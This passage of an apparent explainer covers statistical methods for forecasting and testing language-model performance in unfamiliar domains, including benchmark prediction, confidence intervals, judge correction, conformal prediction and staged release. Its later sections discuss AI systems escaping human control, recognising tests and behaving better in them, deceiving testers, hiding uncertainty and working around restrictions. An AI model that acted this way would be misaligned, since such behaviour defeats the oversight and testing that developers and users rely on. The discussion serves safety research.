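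Suppose the average logit score on a benchmark is 0.405, which corresponds to 60%, and the standard deviation is 1. A new model is usually 0.8 standard deviations above average, but its correction for this kind of benchmark is −0.2. Its predicted logit is 0.405 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.005, or a score of about 73%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, so the method carries over well to new models. Choosing the five benchmarks specifically for prediction lowered the error to 3.93 points.

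These are medians, so half of the errors were larger, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few were very large. The method also needs other models' scores on the target benchmark, and every benchmark in the collection had scores from at least eight models. For a benchmark that nobody has run, BenchPress has no average, no spread and no v₁ or v₂, so it can't make a prediction. The accuracy lines have the same limitation. The tests held out models but never a whole domain.

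Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. Part of their evidence comes from groups of models that all have scores on the same benchmarks. In each group, two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in scores. But the groups are small. The group with the most benchmarks has 13 but includes only six models, and five factors can always explain all the variation among six models. The group with the most models has 42, but only four benchmarks.

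The other evidence comes from Soft-Impute, an older method for filling in missing scores, which predicted hidden scores best with two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore used two factors in BenchPress. This choice is reasonable, but the result doesn't prove that models have only two abilities. When more than three quarters of the scores are missing, there may be too little data to estimate a third factor reliably, even if one exists.

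The first factor tracks general ability. All 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction, and its ranking of the models has a correlation of 0.893 with their ranking by average score. The second factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web searches towards the other.

### Forecasting from the questions

Average scores give no indication of which requests a model will get wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person who takes the test. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, use a version that reads the questions, so that it can also be applied to new ones. For a given model, it sets

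P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), with θ = α + u · φ(question)

Here α is the model's general success rate on a logit scale, u is a list of its abilities, and φ turns the text of a question into a matching list of demands. The method finds the lists that best explain the right and wrong answers in the training data, without anyone naming the abilities in advance.

If α is 0.4, a question that suits the model well might have a second term of 1.6, which makes θ 2.0 and the predicted chance of a right answer 88%. With a second term of −1.4, for a question that suits the model badly, θ is −1.0 and the chance is 27%.

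Shang and colleagues used 11 collections of questions, which they call scenarios, such as mathematics and factual recall. They fitted the method to 80% of the questions in one scenario and tested it on the remaining 20%, and then on questions from the other scenarios. They measured two things by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

- how well the predictions ranked the models on one question
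- how well they ranked the questions for one model

Within a scenario, the predictions ranked both models and questions well. Across scenarios, they sometimes still ranked models well, depending on the pair of scenarios, but their ranking of questions was much closer to chance. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUCs, so the published figures overstate typical performance on both rankings. For ranking questions, nine models in ten did worse than the published figure. If that figure is near 0.5, the predictions were of little or no use for most models.

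The method can rank models correctly even when it misjudges what a question demands, probably because a stronger model tends to do better on all kinds of question. Ranking questions depends entirely on judging those demands correctly, and what makes a mathematics problem hard may be unrelated to what makes a fact obscure. But someone with a single model to deploy needs the ranking of questions. AUC also ignores whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall. The method carries α over from the old scenario, so its probabilities may be far off in the new one even if the ranking is right.

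In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined the demands of each question explicitly rather than inferring them from a statistical fit. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model rate each question on all of them. They then trained a predictor to estimate from these ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. They tested the predictor on 15 models and 63 tasks, including tasks and whole benchmarks held out from training.

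The ratings gave better predictions than comparing the questions' text, especially on the held-out tasks and benchmarks. This makes sense if a rubric for reasoning means the same thing in chemistry and in law, since similar wording may not. An expert can also check a rating, which isn't possible for an unnamed ability. But the rubrics only cover demands that someone thought to include. Tracking a pointer over thousands of Brainfuck commands might count simply as hard reasoning, and a rating of the question alone would not reflect that an agent can avoid the difficulty by using Python.

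### Asking the model

The easiest way to forecast a model's performance is to ask the model. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade their answer as great, ok or bad. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the 11 models. The questions covered medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations.

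The small models mostly predicted their grades no better than guessing, and some did worse. Models trained to reason step by step were often better, but the accuracy of the models' predictions varied greatly by subject. None of the 11 was a leading model of 2026, so the results may understate what newer models can do.

Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each of the five question sets. This improved the predictions of many small models considerably, though often not for scientific programming, perhaps because the judge wasn't good enough to grade those answers. To use the card, a model has to identify the kind of question and look up its usual grade on that kind. This could help a phone determine when to pass a question to a larger model. But the card has no entry for a new domain, so the experiment doesn't show that models can predict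 their performance there.

A model also has to account for its tools when it forecasts its performance. A model that expected to fail in Whitespace would have been right in the first EsoLang-Bench study, but the same forecast would have been wrong for most of the agents.

### How far shared abilities reach

On an optimistic view, a forecaster who knows how capable a model is in general already knows roughly how it will do in an unfamiliar domain. The argument is that language models train on so much text and code that few domains are entirely new to them, and that a few shared abilities account for most of their scores. Even the results on rare programming languages partly fit this view, since the best agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a Python task.

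The evidence for shared abilities is good when it comes to ranking models. BenchPress preserved the order of 92.1% of pairs of models on the same benchmark, not counting reversals between models whose true scores were within five points. Model rankings were also what carried over best between scenarios in the study by Shang and colleagues. A strong general model should normally do better than a weak one in a new domain too.

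Predicting an agent's score is much harder than predicting the order of the agents, as the results on the rare languages roughly show. If we fit a straight line between Terminal-Bench scores and average rare-language scores for five of the six agents, we can use it to predict the sixth agent's average. Doing this for each agent gives an average error of about 20 points, even after replacing one impossible negative prediction with zero. The method is crude and uses very little data, and BenchPress would have drawn on more benchmarks. But the error is this large even with rare-language results from five other agents and a benchmark that put the agents in nearly the right order.

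Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar comparison for a benchmark based on the game Earthborne Rangers. It plots each model's score against the score predicted from an index of general capability, and models can fall above or below the prediction line. A model normally plays ten times and can take notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. Because this score reflects practice, forecasting a model's first game would require a different line.

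Neither body of evidence is a fair sample of new domains. BenchPress relies on benchmarks that many developers chose to report and on which they work to improve their scores. This probably makes scores look more predictable than they would be on an unusual task at a particular firm. Researchers who design tests of novelty, however, look for tasks on which models fail or differ widely, so EsoLang-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerate how often models perform unexpectedly in a new domain. A request to summarise an unfamiliar type of contract is likely to be closer to the training data than a request to write a program in Whitespace, though a forecaster can't confirm this by inspecting the data.

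### Grading the forecasts

People who make such forecasts can at least test their accuracy. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a forecaster, such as the model's developer, sees the results of some initial tests and a description of further ones. Without running the model, the developer predicts whether it will succeed at each further task, and a regulator compares the predictions with the actual results. The two EsoLang-Bench studies would have made a good exercise, in which people saw the scores from prompting alone and predicted the agents' scores.

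Chan suggests that a developer who does little better than 50% on yes-or-no predictions probably doesn't understand how its model's results carry over to other tasks. But 50% is the right standard only if the model succeeds at about half the tasks. If it succeeds at 90% of them, someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests a test that avoids this problem: comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

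Underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but if a regulator penalises only underestimates, developers have a reason to always predict high. Chan therefore suggests also judging the reasoning behind a prediction, or looking for forecasters who consistently overestimate.

The proposal comes with no data, and Chan doesn't know whether people can predict such results well enough to make the exercise worthwhile. A good record of predictions would also apply only to new tasks that resemble the ones in the exercise. Chan acknowledges that a developer in doubt could more simply skip the predictions and test the model on a wider range of tasks.

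## Testing in the new domain, and acting where testing comes too late

Labelled results from the target domain remove the need for assumptions about how that domain differs from the source. The main remaining assumption is that the tested requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. But an affordable sample can miss rare failures, requests can change after the test, and in some uses the first failure might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

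### A first test

Suppose a law firm wants a language model to summarise contracts. A first test has five steps:

1. Define the population of requests, for example every contract that the firm's staff summarised in the past six months, together with the prompt and tools the firm plans to use. Decide what counts as a failure, such as leaving out an obligation.
2. Draw 300 contracts from that list at random. Taking whichever contracts are at hand, or skipping the badly scanned ones, would test a different population.
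3. Have lawyers mark each summary as a pass or a failure.
4. Divide the results by features that someone suspects of mattering, such as the contract's language. Choose these before looking at the results.
5. Report a failure rate and an interval for each group as well as for the whole sample.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3/n.

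| Requests tested, no failures | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With no failures in 300 contracts, the firm can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below about 1%. But if 5% of its contracts are in a foreign language, the sample contains only about 15 of them, and the firm can be 95% confident only that their failure rate is below about 18%. The 1% limit doesn't rule out a rate that high, because an 18% failure rate in foreign-language contracts would add only 0.9 points to the overall rate.

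Getting the group's limit down to 1% would take about 6,000 contracts drawn from the whole list, but only 300 if the firm draws foreign-language contracts directly. The firm can then calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of requests.

Reporting many groups increases the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong. For ten separate groups at 95% confidence each, that chance can reach 40%. Using 99.5% confidence for each group keeps the chance to at most 5%, but raises the limit for 300 failure-free requests from 1.0% to 1.8%. Testers can also split the results only into groups they have thought of, so an average may still hide others.

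If there are some failures, the firm needs a different formula. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods in simulations of small tests and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. For an observed failure rate f in n requests, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

( f + z²/(2n) ± z · √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

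For 12 failures in 300 contracts, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. If three of those failures are among the 15 foreign-language contracts, the interval for that group runs from 7% to 45%. Bootstrap intervals, a popular alternative computed by repeatedly resampling the test results, were too narrow in nearly all of Arawjo's simulations.

Choosing between set-ups can take more data than people expect. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer tests eight prompts for sorting support tickets, each on the same 20 tickets. The highest-scoring prompt would be suboptimal 43% of the time. A suitable statistical comparison could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of tests with 20 tickets, but in 97% of tests with 80.

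### Correcting an automatic grader

Lawyers' time is expensive, so the firm might use another language model as a judge. The judge could grade thousands of summaries cheaply but would make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of automatic ones. If N requests have only the judge's label and n further requests have both kinds, then

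corrected rate = judge's failure rate on the N requests − (judge's failure rate − human failure rate) on the n requests

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 10,000 summaries as failures. Lawyers also grade 300 others, drawn at random from the same population, and find 30 failures. The judge marks 18 of those 30 as failures, along with three good summaries, so its failure rate on the 300 is 7%, compared with the lawyers' 10%. Adding the three-point difference to the judge's original 8% gives a corrected rate of 11%.

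The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 · √( variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N )

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Here it is 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the lawyers' labels alone. The firm would need about 530 human labels to get the same precision without the judge.

The correction makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. A poor judge only makes it less precise, and the simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) show that poor automatic labels can give worse results than using the human labels alone. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), therefore adjusts how much weight the automatic labels get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the automatic labels are biased. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels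 the combination is worth:

effective number of labels = n / ( 1 − ρ² · (1 − n/N) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example ρ² is about 0.48, so the 300 human labels give about as much precision as 560 would without the judge. Arawjo recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers one below 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends 30 or more human labels for each condition, and no fewer than 15.

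The method assumes that the requests with human labels come from the same distribution as those without. If lawyers graded only the short contracts, they would measure the judge's errors only on short contracts. Human labels from the source domain have the same problem, because the judge may make different mistakes in the target domain.

A judge can also be biased in ways that are hard to notice. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples in a judge's prompt while keeping the graded answers fixed. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the measured accuracy on one set of questions rose by 26.8 percentage points, but the judge agreed with people no more often. The paper recommends checking a judge against human labels in each new domain.

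A judge can agree closely with people and still have such a bias. In an example Arawjo constructed, the judge favours long texts and a developer tests a prompt that makes feedback plainer and shorter. On a 25-point scale, the judge's scores showed no real difference between the old and new prompts (−0.08 points). Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per prompt put the new prompt ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Yet a standard measure of agreement between the judge and the human grader was 0.83, high enough to reassure most people.

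Automatic labels help less when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that a related correction improves most on human labels alone when about half of the answers are correct. The formula also treats the judge as perfect if the judge and the lawyers agree on all 30 summaries that both have graded. By the calculation for failure-free tests, the judge could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of summaries.

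### What a passed test leaves open

Even with a failure rate below 1%, a firm that sends the model 100,000 requests a month could have nearly 1,000 failures. The rate also counts a misplaced comma the same as a missing clause that costs a client millions. If the firm can tolerate at most one severe failure per million requests, it would need to test about three million randomly sampled requests without a severe failure to show that the model meets that limit.

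The test also covers only the period the requests came from. Later, the firm may take on clients in a new industry, or the developer may update the model. Testing a fresh random sample every month can reveal such changes. If the failure rate rises to 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, but the model may have been failing for weeks before the sample is tested.

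People also change their requests in response to the model. Staff who see that it handles short contracts well may start sending it long ones and stop checking the results. A sample drawn before the model was in use can't include such requests.

Some users will look for failures on purpose. Suppose a model complies with one in a thousand rephrasings of a harmful request it should refuse. Someone who tries 1,000 independent rephrasings has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, even though testing 300 random ones would probably have produced none.

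Stress tests can find failures that random samples miss, because testers choose or construct requests on which they expect the model to fail. They can look for severe failures that might turn up only once in a million ordinary requests. But the failure rate on a stress test isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. Suppose the model fails on 40 of 200 contracts with contradictory clauses. If a random sample shows that one contract in 200 has such clauses, and the testers' examples are typical of those contracts, these failures add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

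A stress test that finds no failures doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate either, because the result depends on how good the testers were at finding weaknesses. After fixing the failures that testers found, a developer needs new requests of the same kind to check whether the fix works beyond those examples.

### When the first failure would be too costly

Monthly samples and corrections are useful only if people can recover from the failures they find. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith considers a failure they could not recover from, a full loss of control over an advanced AI system. He calls an input dangerous if it gives the system a real opportunity to escape human control, and safe otherwise. Developers can test the system on safe inputs, but testing it on dangerous ones would create the risk they want to avoid. Carlsmith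 calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

According to the two-worlds argument, safe tests can never distinguish two systems that behave differently only on dangerous inputs. But Carlsmith points out that he can be confident a close friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance, and that the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt. A system also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every possible one.

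Carlsmith names five things that make the problem harder for advanced AI:

- People may be unable to judge the system's behaviour even on safe inputs, for instance when it takes many complicated actions.
- Developers may recognise bad behaviour on safe inputs without being able to correct it.
- Some informative tests are impossible for now, such as how the system would behave if it were much more intelligent.
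- The system may deliberately mislead the people testing it.
- Nobody understands its internal workings well.

Deliberate deception would undermine the statistics of testing most directly, because a test score predicts performance in use only if the model treats test requests like any others. If a system can recognise tests and behaves better in them, a larger test would not help, because every request in it would still be a test. Developers could present the system with a fake opportunity to do something dangerous, but Carlsmith wouldn't rely on this, because a more capable system might realise it is fake.

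He therefore divides the problem into steps. Developers first get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, check accurately that it does, and make sure it isn't faking good behaviour. They then rule out other reasons it might stop following instructions on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that forbid the harmful actions. He expects intensive stress-testing, with AI systems doing much of the work, to help with the first step, though training away bad behaviour in one place could make it appear in another. He considers deception the hardest part.

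### Recognising unfamiliar requests

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut proposes that AI systems should learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. He argues that training can't cover every situation, because the world keeps changing, and that it can't always teach a system what to do in a new one. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on surfaces that never had a vase on them. Its training data don't show whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would settle such cases, but it would take too many people and might be too slow. Plaut therefore wants systems to ask for help when they are uncertain, and to do something safe, such as nothing, until help arrives.

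This approach depends on how well the system recognises unfamiliar cases. In the earlier implant example, the classifier is 95% accurate on patients without an implant and 70% accurate on the half of patients who have one. If a detector refers 90% of the implant patients to a doctor and nobody else, the classifier is 92.7% accurate on the remaining 55% of patients. If the detector refers the same number of patients at random, accuracy on the rest stays at 82.5%.

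Plaut and his colleagues tested several detectors in CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a more capable player whenever a detector signalled.

The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every moment, so longer attempts were more likely to include a request. Some more elaborate detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that a small object in a new place is subtler than the changes such detectors usually have to find. The time-based method worked only because running to the wall did no harm. Where the wrong action causes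 damage at once, a request for help after a long attempt would come too late.

For language models, the model's own confidence is a more promising signal. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that chat models assigned to their chosen answers didn't match how often those answers were right, but they helped separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. Someone could therefore have the model abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, but would need labelled examples from the new domain to know how many of the remaining answers are wrong. This method also misses the confident errors that a shortcut can cause.

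Agents can also quit a task. In another experiment, Plaut and his colleagues added a paragraph to the prompts of 12 language models telling them when to quit, for instance if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Across 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Quitting may not have caused the improvement, since any reminder about safety might have had a similar effect. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the scores.

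An agent can't learn by trial and error when a wrong choice is permanent, as when one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to none. Plaut and his colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can still do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure their similarity perfectly, which Plaut considers unrealistic.

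A second result covers agents that have no mentor but can decline to act. It assumes that situations arise independently from a fixed distribution and that the reward for acting changes gradually as they become less familiar. For example, if acting earns 1 in the most familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, the reward can't be negative within 0.5 units of that situation. The agent can try acting near familiar situations and decline in distant ones.

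All of this could fail if a system doesn't cooperate, since it could hide its uncertainty or not ask for help. Plaut agrees. He wants developers to use the approach during training, to produce an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so has a reason to ask for help. He doesn't intend it to catch misbehaving systems after release. Using it in training could make the deception Carlsmith describes less likely, but it wouldn't detect a system that is already deceptive.

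### Abstaining with a guarantee

Conformal prediction provides a rule for abstaining that comes with a statistical guarantee. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and a person decides whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one answer. For a 90% guarantee, the method works as follows:

1. Take 999 labelled examples that played no part in training. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
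2. Put the scores in order and use the 900th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct answer.

That figure is an average over all inputs, including those sent to a person. Suppose a task has two possible answers and 40% of the sets contain both. Those sets always include the correct answer, so all the errors are in the other 60%. The error rate there could be as high as 10/60, or 17%.

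Under covariate shift, the method gives each example its importance weight. It orders the examples from best to worst score and sets the threshold at the score where their cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new input's weight, placed at the worst possible score. The more common an input is in the target relative to the source, the higher its threshold and the more answers its set may contain. If the 999 example weights average 1, any input with a weight above 111 gets a set containing every possible answer, so a person has to decide.

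The method therefore abstains automatically on inputs that were very rare in the source, but it requires covariate shift to hold and the weights to be correct. If the data used to calculate the weights don't show who has an implant, patients with implants get ordinary weights, and the model may give a single wrong answer more often than the guarantee allows.

### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release limits the damage from unforeseen errors. A developer starts with few users or low stakes and expands only if the results are good. The size of each stage can depend on how many failures people will accept. After 300 requests without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1%. If the law firm will accept up to ten expected failures in the next stage, that stage can contain 1,000 requests. If those also produce no failures, the limit for all 1,300 requests is about 0.23%, and the next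 stage can contain about 4,300.

This calculation holds only if the requests in each stage resemble those in earlier stages. Volunteers may be more careful or more skilled than later users, so choosing the first users at random is better. People must also notice failures soon enough to stop, and recognise when an expansion brings in a new kind of request. If the first contract in a new language arrives in the third stage, the earlier results offer little evidence about it.

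Staged release can't help if a single failure would be catastrophic. In that case, the early stages can include only safe inputs, and someone has to infer from the system's behavior on them how it will behave on dangerous ones.

### Inferring the untested case from graded ones

Carlsmith gives an example in which such an inference seems reasonable. Suppose an AI system has access to a button that would give it more computing power and help with most tasks, and its developers train it not to press the button. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can first keep fans of three other teams, the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, out of training, and check that the system doesn't press the button when it first meets each group. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins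 fans.

Developers can also order the tests so that each comes closer to the untested case. An agent that makes payments might control £100, then £1,000, then £10,000, before anyone trusts it with £1 million. If its failure rate stays about the same at each step, that is evidence that it will do so at the next. The evidence is stronger if the developers predicted each result.

The inference can fail if, for example, the outcome changes abruptly between the last test and the real case. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where sizes of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, tests on spots of 1, 2 and 2.9 mm would not reveal the increase. Plaut notes that a better measure of similarity would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart, but choosing that measure requires knowing about the threshold. He suggests that systems might also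 learn from close calls, such as two cars nearly colliding, which show that a situation was dangerous even though nothing went wrong.

The real case might also involve something that none of the tests did. Fans of one team differ from fans of another in much the same way as the tested groups differ from each other, but whatever makes an input dangerous is missing from every safe test. With £1 million, for example, the payment agent might be able to hire people to work around its restrictions, which it couldn't do with £10,000. Carlsmith adds that safe versions of problems such as power corrupting its holder may not capture everything that matters about the dangerous versions.

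A third possibility is that the system changes between the tests and the real case. Carlsmith recommends improving a system's capabilities only while it receives safe inputs, then testing it again before exposing it to dangerous ones. Otherwise the developers would be extrapolating to a new situation and a new system at once. The inference also fails, however gradual the steps are, if the system behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested.

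People disagree about how much the record of current systems supports such an inference. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers make mistakes that people wouldn't, but can still be reliable enough for practical use outside their training distribution. He also finds that the good behaviour of current language models carries over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs, and argues that anyone who counts the models' failures as evidence should count these successes too. He expects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he is criticising, to reply that the generalisation that matters most is importantly different from these cases.

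Carlsmith partly shares this worry. He suspects that a step into the unknown will remain no matter how much safe testing comes first, but he hopes that a better understanding of how AI systems work internally will make that step smaller.
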